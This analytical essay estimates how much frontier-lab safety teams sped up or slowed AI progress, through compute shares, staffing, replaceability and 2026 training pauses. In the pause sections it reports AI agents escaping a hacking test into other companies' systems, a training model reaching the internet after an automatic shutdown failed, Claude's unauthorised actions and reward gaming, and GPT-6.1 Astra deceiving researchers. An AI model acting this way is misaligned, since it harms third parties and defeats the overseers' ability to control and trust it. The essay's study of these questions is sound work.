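The delay stays below 3.1 months for every elasticity in the table, because total compute grows by a factor of 50/35 in that time at Gan's growth rate. A lab that started 3.1 months late with a 35% share would have as much research compute at each stage as the full-speed lab had, so it would finish exactly 3.1 months late. A lab that starts on time with the same share must finish sooner. The same reasoning limits the gain from closing the safety team to 25 days.

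The ceiling is this low only because compute grows so fast. If compute doubled once a year, raising safety's share to 20% would delay progress by 2.6 months instead of 2.1, and the ceiling would be 6.2 months. A larger research share shortens the delay. Starting from Dean and Larsen's 66%, a cut of 15 percentage points delays progress by about a month and a half.

The estimate assumes that safety compute adds nothing to capability, which is too pessimistic for techniques such as AI feedback that also made models more useful. If some of the safety team's experiments improved the models, closing the team would save less than 16 days. The formula also covers only one lab, and Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

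Making labs do more safety work could even speed them up. In Gan's model, three labs choose their research shares while racing for a commercial prize. Their main reason to hold back is the risk of a catastrophe, which safety research reduces. If a rule makes every lab use 25% of its compute for safety, they respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research and, according to the formula, finish about two months early.

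That would leave nothing for customers, which no real company would accept. The result occurs because the labs in the model do not care about revenue until the race ends. In a weaker, more believable version, a lab that feels safer is willing to move faster and leaves less for customers.

### Where safety staff would otherwise work

People are harder to reassign than chips because they can refuse. Many safety researchers have the skills for capability work. According to OODA Loop, Leike was involved in InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 before he resigned. When OpenAI disbanded his team, it moved the remaining members to other jobs in the company, so it evidently thought they would be useful there.

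Yet a lab that closes a safety team may not keep the people who worked on it. Fortune (2024) names eight people who left OpenAI in the months after Leike and Sutskever resigned, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. Their reasons probably differed, and not all of them had worked on Superalignment. As with hiring, the effect on frontier progress also depends on whether the people who leave join a rival lab.

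One can extend Gan's formula to include staff by assuming that researchers have the same elasticity as compute, 0.5. Suppose the safety staff would add 10% to the number of capability researchers, in line with the rough estimate earlier. Suppose also that the lab doesn't replace them and uses their chips for capability work. If all of them switched to capability work, the second milestone would arrive about 32 days early. If half switched and the rest left, it would arrive 24 days early. If they all left, it would arrive 16 days early because of the chips alone.

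The 32-day figure is probably too high, even if every safety researcher would switch to capability research. The period Gan describes begins when AI can already do machine learning engineering, so human researchers should matter less then than they do now. Soni reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Such agents run on chips, so a lab can increasingly use compute to replace missing staff. A safety team's compute may therefore come to matter more for the pace of AI progress than its headcount.

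Labs can also staff safety-related work without taking people from capability research. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than Glass.ai had counted on the company's whole safety staff in March. Because these engineers came from product work, the main effect was probably that customers got some features later or not at all.

Moving engineers to reliability work may still have slowed capability research somewhat. AI took part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work by August, so a delayed improvement to Claude could slow the company's own researchers. But those researchers also lose time when the systems they depend on fail, and the engineers who moved may have saved them some of that time.

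## Delayed launches and paused training runs

Safety work affects the pace of AI progress most visibly when a lab holds back a finished model or stops training a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. How much this slows progress depends on what the lab stops and on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### What different delays cost

Suppose a lab has a new model ready on 1 June and expects to finish its successor on 1 December. If it delays the launch by a month but continues its research, customers get the new model on 1 July and the lab still expects to finish the successor on 1 December. The lab loses a month of sales, and some customers may choose a rival. But its researchers can already use the new model, and some of the chips that would have served customers are free for experiments. Rivals can't study the model's answers, or train their own models on them, until July.

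If the lab launches on time and then pauses training for a month, it keeps its sales, but the successor could arrive as late as 1 January. The delay is shorter if the lab catches up afterwards or finds other useful work for its chips during the pause.

If the lab cancels the new model, it loses everything the model would have earned before December. Cancelling doesn't necessarily delay the successor, which might come early if the lab moves people and chips to it. The lab can also reuse the cancelled model's training data and code, and sometimes the network itself.

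A late launch doesn't show that a lab's research is late, because research can run well ahead of launches. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

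### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it to the public until March 2023. The company said that month that it had not wanted to speed up AI progress by demonstrating frontier capabilities. It did not cite a safety team's finding that Claude was dangerous. It launched the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

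Anthropic held Claude back, but OpenAI released a chatbot first, launching ChatGPT in November 2022. If Claude had come out that summer and caused the same stir, the race between Google and Microsoft might have begun months earlier. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT sped up AI progress by one to four weeks. If that is a fair guide, holding Claude back may have slowed progress by a similar amount, assuming a chatbot from a little-known company would have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did.

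OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers from GPT-4, and the group that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. OpenAI used some of the results to train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests.

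Safety work accounts for only part of the seven months before GPT-4's launch. OpenAI also had to turn a raw network into a product that followed instructions, and it used the same post-training for both this and safety. Microsoft was running GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot five weeks before OpenAI launched it. OpenAI had asked forecasters how the release might affect the pace of AI progress. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI did not wait.

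### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had escaped a hacking test and broken into other companies' systems. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning used far less computing power while researchers adapted their work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

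Forlini (2026) describes the pause as covering "some aspects of AI training". During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Until 6 August, OpenAI used most of the chips running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models to test the security improvements.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where Astra could run because of early evidence that it might be capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall.

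These figures imply that total chip use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI moved chips equal to about half of Astra's earlier allocation (0.592 × 0.85 = 0.503) to other models. This increased those models' allocation by 17.2%, so they must already have had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. OpenAI presumably used the reassigned chips for less valuable research, or it would already have been using them that way.

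OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The run lost 39 days if it would otherwise have been under way from 20 July, and fewer if OpenAI had planned to start it later.

The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

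OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It blocked the models in training from accessing the internet.

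Restricting internal use may have slowed research more than the lost training time suggests. In mid-August, AI agents put in 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. Researchers who lost their best agents for 11 days could presumably still use weaker models, but would have worked more slowly. The pause affected product launches less, since OpenAI released new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models during it.

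### Anthropic's pauses

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a partial pause. Nolan (2026) describes the company as the second leading lab to do so.

The pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with the tools and scoring a model needs to practise them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it lasted several weeks and followed incidents in which Claude had acted without authorisation during external hacking tests. The pause was probably under way when Anthropic made its statement on 14 August, but the two are compatible because Anthropic had paused only certain environments, not all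 training of its best models.

Anthropic used the time to build a system that detects attempts to escape a training environment. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some environments still needed human review. The company had also suspended hacking tests of unreleased models by outside groups, and had briefly suspended its own.

Anthropic had already interrupted its work twice that year. In February, it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, for example by adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that did not work.

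These interruptions may have made up for some of the delay they caused, because a model learns little from a broken task, and a model that cheats on coding exercises is less useful to programmers. A lab with no interest in catastrophic risk would have had reason to make many of the same repairs.

The security effort that began in April more clearly drew people away from capability research. Besides reassigning product engineers, Anthropic moved some researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

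### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the new model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

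GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6.1, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The delay may have set them back by less than that if GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.1 is the clearest case in 2026 of alignment tests stopping a launch. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. But business customers care about both, so product staff might have objected to the launch even without a safety team.

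### Who caused the delays

| Case | Length | What stopped | What continued | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022–23 | 9–12 months | Public release | Research | Concern about speeding up AI |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | 7 months | Public release | Testing, product work, other launches | Safety testing and product work |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 3 days of training | Progress on one run | The run, from an earlier point | Signs of cheating in training |
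| Anthropic, April 2026 | About a month | Changes to training environments | Repairs to the environments | Flawed environments |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 2 weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research | Security failure |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Less than 4 weeks after the 7 August finding | Release and some development | Work on other models | Evidence of dangerous hacking ability |
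| Anthropic, August 2026 | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments | Other training | Unauthorised actions in outside tests |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Other launches, security testing | Security failure caught by monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | 17–47 days until GPT-6.2 | Release of that version | Work leading to GPT-6.2 | Internal alignment tests |

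Safety teams account for only part of this lost time. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, any management would have had to pause and fix the problem. The safety team may have shortened the pause by knowing what to fix, or lengthened it by demanding more evidence that training was safe. Its influence is clearer in September, when a configuration error let the model out. Without monitoring, OpenAI might not have noticed the error, and training would have continued.

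No outside body seems to have ordered any of these delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Outsiders may have had more influence on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release in spring 2026 because of its hacking ability. One observer with no inside knowledge thought that tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute had been critical to that decision.

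Commercial timing is harder to rule out. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for recklessness could have cost them money. GPT-6.2 then came out only days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

### Whether one lab's delay slows the frontier

OpenAI's largest run may have lost up to 39 days before 28 August and another 11 in September, or 50 in total. On the Epoch scores given earlier, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's best public model by two points, which is about 52 days of progress at 14 points a year. Because the scores are rounded, the lead could have been from 26 to 78 days. Even if Anthropic had carried on at full speed, a 50-day delay at OpenAI could have delayed the frontier by much of that time.

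Anthropic also paused some of its training, which left it less able to take the lead. When two leading labs slow down in the same month, they delay the frontier more than either could alone, even without an agreement. But OpenAI's run could have lost at most 50 days, and the company did other useful research in that time.

Gan looks at a much longer slowdown. In the model described in the last section, three labs each put half of their compute into capability research as they race for a commercial prize. Gan supposes that one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three if a common rule bound them. The other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls only 27% as much as it would under the common rule.

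Gan measures the benefit in terms of risk, but the formula for arrival dates also gives the effect on the pace of progress. The frontier reaches the final milestone as soon as any lab does, so the delay depends on the two unrestrained labs.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Share of the common rule's risk reduction | Frontier delay from one lab's restraint | Frontier delay from a common rule |
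|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 27% | 2.1 months | 51 months |
| 5% | 44% | 28% | 0.7 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 46% | 30% | 0.5 months | 10 months |

In Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would, but causes only about 4% to 5% of the delay. Each lab creates a third of the danger, so a lab that nearly stops removes most of its own third even if its rivals keep going.

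The two rivals slow down because they now compete mostly with each other for the prize. Each expects to win about half the time instead of a third, so another month's lead raises its expected earnings by a smaller percentage. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of each company's value, a modest cut by one lab would make the others speed up.

Gan also expects that voluntary promises to go slowly will fail, because each lab could gain by breaking them. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

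The model doesn't describe short pauses well, because it assumes that a lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race. A two-week pause may end before a rival can change its plans.

### Whether caution hands the lead to reckless labs

Some people who want AI regulation worry that safety research slows only the labs that take it seriously. When researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, only cautious labs adopt it. Reckless labs then release better models sooner, attract more investment and use their stronger AI to speed up their own research, until the least careful company leads. On this view, better safety research without enforcement could leave frontier AI progress as fast as before.

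US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about countries, saying America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reports. According to Axios, Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, objecting to one developer stopping while others went ahead. Six months later Anthropic paused some training anyway, so a lab's written policy isn't a reliable guide to what it will do after an incident.

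The new safeguards do use extra compute for as long as they stay in place. OpenAI estimates that where it monitors a model, the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run it. If capability research needed 20% more compute for the same results, the final milestone would come about a month later under Gan's formula. That is an upper limit, because much of a training run's compute goes to updating the model, and the 20% doesn't apply to that part. Even so, a permanent safeguard could delay OpenAI more than the 11-day pause did, and a reckless lab could avoid the delay by not using the safeguard.

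The claim that small leads keep growing is less convincing. If a lab's progress depends only on its own earlier research, a lab that falls 30 days behind stays 30 days behind, although those 30 days become a larger gap in capability as progress accelerates. To fall further behind in time, the cautious lab would have to lose something else, such as customers, investors or chips. This could well happen after a long delay, but there is little sign that it happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that summer, and they still had the top two models on Epoch's index in the autumn.

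A delay by the leader can also slow the labs behind it, just as ChatGPT's launch sped up OpenAI's rivals. Until the leader launches, its rivals have less reason to rush out a response and no new product to imitate, and they may not know which ideas are worth copying.

Gan's main model leaves this out because it assumes labs learn nothing from each other. If the three labs instead shared every discovery immediately, and one nearly stopped its research while the others still used 50% of their compute for it, the average share would fall to about 33%. By Gan's formula, all three would then reach the final milestone about 2.3 months late. Real labs share much less, so the rivals of a lab that stopped would lose less time.

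This reply applies better to launch delays than to training pauses. Rivals have nothing new to copy while a lab holds back a finished model, but labs usually keep selling their released models during a training pause. For example, GPT-6 Astra was already out when OpenAI's September pause began, so rivals could keep studying it.

Holding back a dangerous model may also prevent an accident that would have slowed everyone. In an online discussion of Claude Mythos, one commenter argued that an early release might have led to attacks on a bank or a government, and then laws restricting AI. The commenter was only slightly more confident than not in this argument, and thought the delay had almost no effect on the race. If the argument is right, a safety team can delay its own lab's launch and still leave AI progressing faster than it would have after a disaster.

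## Whether labs would hire someone else

A safety team can greatly change the pace of AI progress even if each of its members changes it very little. According to the replaceability argument, if a researcher who worries about AI turns down a safety job, the lab can offer it to the next candidate, and the same work gets done. People use this argument to defend taking lab jobs, since someone else would otherwise do the same harm, and to claim that refusing one achieves nothing.

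The idea was prominent in 80,000 Hours' early advice. If a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations that another surgeon would mostly have performed anyway, the first has saved far fewer than 100 lives. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented this too simply, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

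### Who would get the job instead

By the crude estimate given earlier, one researcher's four years of capability work might bring a milestone forward by six hours. Suppose a worried safety researcher's techniques bring it forward by three hours, and their tests and objections push it back by two. Their work then brings the milestone forward by one hour, but whether taking the job speeds up AI also depends on who would otherwise have had the job.

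| Who gets the job if the worried researcher declines | That person's effect on AI's arrival | Effect of the worried researcher accepting |
|---|---|---|
| An equally worried safety researcher | 1 hour sooner | None |
| A less worried one who does more commercially useful work | 4 hours sooner | 3 hours later |
| A capability researcher hired with the same money | 6 hours sooner | 5 hours later |
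| Nobody | None | 1 hour sooner |

All of these figures except the six hours are invented. The worried researcher does the same work in every row, but taking the job can speed AI up, slow it down or make no difference.

The table leaves out what the other candidate does next. If the capability researcher goes to a rival lab that creates a job for them, their six hours of acceleration happen anyway, and the worried researcher has sped AI up by an hour after all. If the other candidate is equally worried, missing out on the job frees them to do something else, such as test models at METR or campaign for a halt. The forum post *replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes such a job may mostly advance the priorities of the person they displace, which can differ from their own.

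In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described two kinds of technical safety job at frontier labs. Researchers test new ideas, and other staff build those ideas into products. They said labs fill the product jobs largely with engineers they already employ. If an outsider declines one of these product jobs, an engineer probably moves over from elsewhere in the company. Unless the lab then replaces that engineer, its other work loses someone and may slow slightly.

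Research jobs are more open to people from fellowships, many of whom presumably share the worried researcher's concerns. It is harder to say how often a lab spends the money on a capability researcher instead. The closest public example is OpenAI, which reassigned the remaining members of its Superalignment team.

### How many jobs one more researcher adds

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much a new worker displaces others. *Do Immigrants Take American Jobs?* (Angrist, 2024) derives it from a 1980 model of immigration, but the reasoning applies to anyone who joins a labour market.

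When one more person is willing to work, pay falls very slightly. Employers respond by creating some extra jobs, and some other workers leave for a different field. Pay settles where the extra jobs and the departures together make room for one person. On average,

increase in total employment = D / (D + S)

D is the size of the elasticity of demand, and S is the elasticity of supply. If pay fell by 1%, employers would expand their workforce by D%, and the number of people willing to do the work would shrink by S%.

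In a field of 1,000 safety researchers, a newcomer adds 0.1% to supply. If D is 1 and S is 0.5, pay falls by about 0.067%, employers create 0.67 of a job, and 0.33 of an existing researcher leaves. If D is 1 and S is 3, researchers leave much more readily, so pay falls by only 0.025% and employers create 0.25 of a job. The formula works in reverse when somebody drops out, which removes 0.67 of a job in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

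A fraction of a job is the probability that a refusal removes one job. At 0.25, about one refusal in four removes a job and the other three change nothing. At 0.67, about two in three remove one.

Nobody seems to have measured D or S for safety researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a newcomer probably adds less than half a job in fields such as banking, where people can easily do something else. In charities, whose staff strongly want that kind of work, a newcomer adds perhaps between half a job and one job. Safety researchers resemble both groups, because many care about the mission and many could work elsewhere in machine learning.

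Estimates can differ widely even for well-studied occupations. 80,000 Hours mentions a study of nurses that estimated the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one that estimated it at 0.1. With D at 1, these estimates would give anything from 0.21 to 0.91 of a job. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

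Kuhn mainly objects that some employers hire everyone who is good enough rather than filling a fixed number of jobs, so nobody replaces a person who turns a job down. D is then effectively infinite, and the formula gives an effect of one whole job. A commenter replied that employers raise their standards as a field gets more crowded, which brings the long-run effect back towards the ordinary estimate.

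### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

Junior safety researchers look fairly easy to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships this year. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its own programme since early 2025. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from the company. If that rate held across all cohorts, at least 100 people have trained with Anthropic's researchers and received no full-time offer.

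If somebody turns down a fellowship place, it may stay empty, even though many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many of these fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, evidently because the organisers don't think the next applicant is good enough.

Senior researchers are much scarcer. MATS Research was told that each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 jobs open on 17 June at eight safety organisations, excluding frontier labs. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title.

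A senior researcher who joins a lab may even increase its staff by more than one person. If a new team leader can supervise four juniors whom the lab would otherwise have turned away, the lab gains five people. The formula cannot give a figure above one because it treats all workers as interchangeable and assumes that newcomers do not affect how many people employers want to hire.

The labs' own hiring limits are less clear. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised several jobs on Google DeepMind's safety team and wrote that they were not looking for one type of person but wanted "excellent people". This sounds as if the team would hire anyone good enough, but job advertisements often give that impression. By contrast, some larger organisations in the MATS interviews had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. Where such a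 cap is binding, an extra applicant does not increase the number of jobs.

### What an offer shows

80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is a weak defence of harmful work at AI companies. Hiring is imperfect, but a job offer is a reason to think the person will do the job better than the next candidate. High pay and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so hiring another worker increases the amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to carry much weight.

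A job offer suggests that someone is better than the runner-up, but it does not show what they are better at. Someone unusually good at making a method work in a product speeds the lab up more than the runner-up would have, while someone unusually good at finding reasons to delay a launch slows it down more.

High pay is weaker evidence because the formula depends on how hiring responds when pay changes, and a high salary is compatible with almost any response. Labs also pay ordinary software engineers very well, so high pay is not a sign that safety researchers in particular are scarce.

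Replaceability is hard to model, which is a good reason not to rely on a precise figure, but applicants can still learn something about their own case. 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. A lab with two equally good finalists could fill the job without the applicant much more easily than a lab that has been searching for a year.

Joe Rogero of MIRI argues that someone who says "better me than the alternative" is making three assumptions. The first is that they will not advance capabilities more than another engineer would. Rogero accepts that this may be true, but he would not want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. The second is that they will make AI safer, which he doubts because of the commercial pressure on safety research. The third is that policy work would not do more good, which he calls a mistake because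 many policymakers are privately worried and most Americans support regulation.

Only his point about advancing capabilities concerns the pace of AI progress. The rest of his reply is about where a person can do the most good. Replaceability supports that part, because little is lost when an easily replaced researcher leaves the lab to do work that nobody else would do.

### When a whole community refuses

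In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen says it is limiting to treat taking a lab job only as an individual decision. He compares refusing such a job to joining a protest, which works better when more people turn up.

80,000 Hours notes that if one extra worker seems to change nothing but 1,000 do change something, then each has, on average, a thousandth of the effect. So it is inconsistent to say that one person refusing a lab job achieves nothing while 1,000 people refusing achieve a lot, unless people who refuse together change something that they would not change separately.

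They probably do, because a lab's replacements come largely from the same community. Other members can step in when one person refuses, but if the whole community refuses, most of the potential replacements are unavailable too, so S is smaller. If S fell from 3 to 1 while D stayed at 1, each refusal would remove half a job instead of a quarter, so 300 refusals would remove 150 jobs instead of 75. This estimate is rough, because the formula describes small changes and 300 people would be nearly half of the about 620 technical safety researchers counted in 2025.

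Labs could still recruit new fellowship graduates or move their own engineers into safety work. But they would have fewer experienced people to supervise these newcomers, which makes several hundred researchers harder to replace than one.

A mass refusal could slow AI or speed it up, depending on whether the jobs were filled and by whom. Based on the invented hours in the table, leaving 300 jobs empty would delay AI by about 12 days, because the lab would lose techniques that saved more time than the team's objections took up. If all 300 jobs went to capability researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI, it would arrive about two months sooner. Diminishing returns would shrink both figures. Ellen's argument depends more on how the refusal would affect the labs' reputation.

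### Harm and benefit shrink together

If a lab would have filled a job anyway, the person who takes it is responsible for less of the harm and good that result. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person whose true effect is half of what it appears to be, but half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

Suppose a safety researcher's work brings AI forward by four hours and makes it somewhat safer. If their taking the job adds only a quarter of a job to the total, they are responsible for one hour and a quarter of the added safety. Both effects shrink by the same proportion, so being replaceable can't turn a harmful job into a good one. It does make the job matter less compared with something nobody else would have done, such as giving away a third of one's salary.

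Both sides sometimes apply the argument only where it helps them. A defender of lab jobs may say that someone else would soon have found a commercially useful technique, and still claim full credit for its safety benefits. Habryka made this complaint about RLHF. A critic may say that an extra safety researcher makes no difference to safety because the lab would have hired another, and still blame that researcher for speeding up AI.

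Discounting two effects differently is consistent if there is a reason for it. A commenter on Ellen's post thought that even capability jobs at the labs were probably worth taking, because someone else would do the work about as well but without the same concern about safety. That is plausible for capability jobs, where the next candidate may never have thought much about the risks, but less plausible for safety research jobs, where the next candidate has probably come through the same fellowships with the same worries.

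## Adding up the effects and why the total is uncertain

Even if each researcher is easy to replace, all the safety teams together may have changed the pace of AI a great deal. Estimating their total effect requires combining every way they could have sped up or slowed down progress, but the existing estimates measure very different things.

| Route | Effect on AI's arrival | Estimate | What it covers | How firm it is |
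|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT | Sooner | 2 days to 2 weeks; at the extremes, under a day to 8 weeks | One technique | Worked out from two people's guesses |
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Sooner | A few days | One person | His own guess |
| Other safety techniques | Mostly sooner | None in days | Several techniques | Measured on tests, but not as time |
| Reputation | Sooner | 6 days | One lab's recruits | Invented example |
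| Campaigners absorbed by labs | Sooner, unless insiders' warnings outweigh it | About 4 days | Safety staff at four labs | Assumed probability |
| A careful lab provoking its rivals | Sooner | 3 to 5 months | A whole lab | One critic's guess |
| Compute used for safety | Later | 10 to 16 days | One lab's team | A model with one disclosed input |
| Staff who could do capability work | Later | 0 to 16 days | One lab's team | A model with assumed inputs |
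| Paused training | Later | Up to 50 days | One lab's largest run | Known dates, disputed cause |

Adding up this column would be a mistake because Christiano's figure of a few days overlaps with the RLHF row, and the critic's figure of three to five months covers everything Anthropic did, including selling Claude.

### A low, a middle and a high case

To get a usable total, we need to ask a single question: if no frontier lab had ever had a safety team, how much sooner or later would the most capable models of late 2026 have arrived?

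Only the compute entry can come from a formula. Gan's formula for arrival dates covers 18 months, but it also works for the past four years if compute doubled every six months throughout. The 1.83 in the formula then becomes 15, because 2^(48/12) − 1 = 15. If labs had moved 6% of their research compute from safety to capability, the share Anthropic disclosed for one week, then

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √0.94 × 15 = 15.54

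and *T* is 47.5 months instead of 48. Safety compute therefore cost about 15 days. If customers had received half of the freed chips, the figure would be about 8 days. With Gan's assumed shares, in which safety uses 5% of all compute and capability research uses 50%, it would be about 24 days.

In the next table, a plus sign means safety teams sped up AI progress by that many weeks, and a minus sign means they slowed it down.

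| Entry, in weeks | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0 | +1 | +8 | Christiano's and Habryka's guesses |
| Other techniques | 0 | +1 | +3 | Assumed |
| Reputation | 0 | +0.5 | +2 | Assumed |
| Campaigning and warnings | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Assumed |
| Compute | −3 | −2 | −1 | Gan's formula, with assumed growth and shares |
| Staff | −3 | −1 | 0 | Assumed |
| Launch delays and pauses | −7 | −1 | 0 | Assumed, within known dates |
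| **Total** | **−13.5** | **−1.5** | **+12.5** | |

Five of the seven rows in the table are assumptions, and other reasonable choices would change the middle case. The total is therefore not a finding about what safety teams did, and the table is useful only for showing which inputs matter.

In the middle case, safety teams delay progress by a week and a half over four years, or less than 1%. Raising only the RLHF entry to its high value turns this into a gain of five and a half weeks, and any RLHF value above two and a half weeks gives a net gain. Raising the entry for other techniques to three weeks gives a slight gain, and a high value for reputation brings the total to exactly zero. No other row can produce a gain on its own, but lowering the estimated delays from compute and staff together would.

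The low and high cases are both unlikely, because every entry would have to be at its extreme at once. If the entries are independent, their uncertainties partly cancel. Adding the squares of each entry's distance from the middle case and taking the square root gives a narrower range, from about 8 weeks later to 6 weeks sooner. RLHF accounts for more than 80% of the squared distance on the "sooner" side, and pauses account for more than 80% on the "later" side. Better information about RLHF and pauses would therefore narrow the range far more than better information about all the other entries.

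The pause entry varies so much because the low case is based on the assumptions that safety teams caused the loss of all 50 days that OpenAI's largest run may have lost, and that every frontier lab waited. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. If so, the right figure is much closer to one week than to seven weeks.

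### Too few labs to compare

Researchers usually measure a small effect by comparing many similar cases. Suppose labs differ in speed by about 20% for reasons unrelated to safety, and having a safety team changes a lab's speed by 2%. A common rule of thumb for the sample needed is

16 × (20 / 2)² = 1,600

Comparing labs that have safety teams with labs that don't would require about 1,600 of each. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier labs, and they copy one another's methods. A lab with no safety team can still use RLHF, so even a perfect comparison would not measure the effect of any technique that had spread to every lab.

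The alternative is a natural experiment, in which some event changes one lab's safety work for reasons unrelated to the lab's pace of AI progress. A few events might qualify.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. Four months later it released o1, which changed how the whole industry trained its models. Comparing OpenAI's progress before and after May 2024 would mostly measure the effect of that change in training. Even without o1, the effect of dissolving the team would probably have been too small to see, because the team was small and OpenAI kept other safety staff.

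xAI has very few safety staff, but it is also younger than OpenAI and has a different owner, different products and different access to chips. If it fell behind, its lack of safety staff might have nothing to do with it. Causation can also run the other way, since a lab that is already succeeding can afford a larger safety team.

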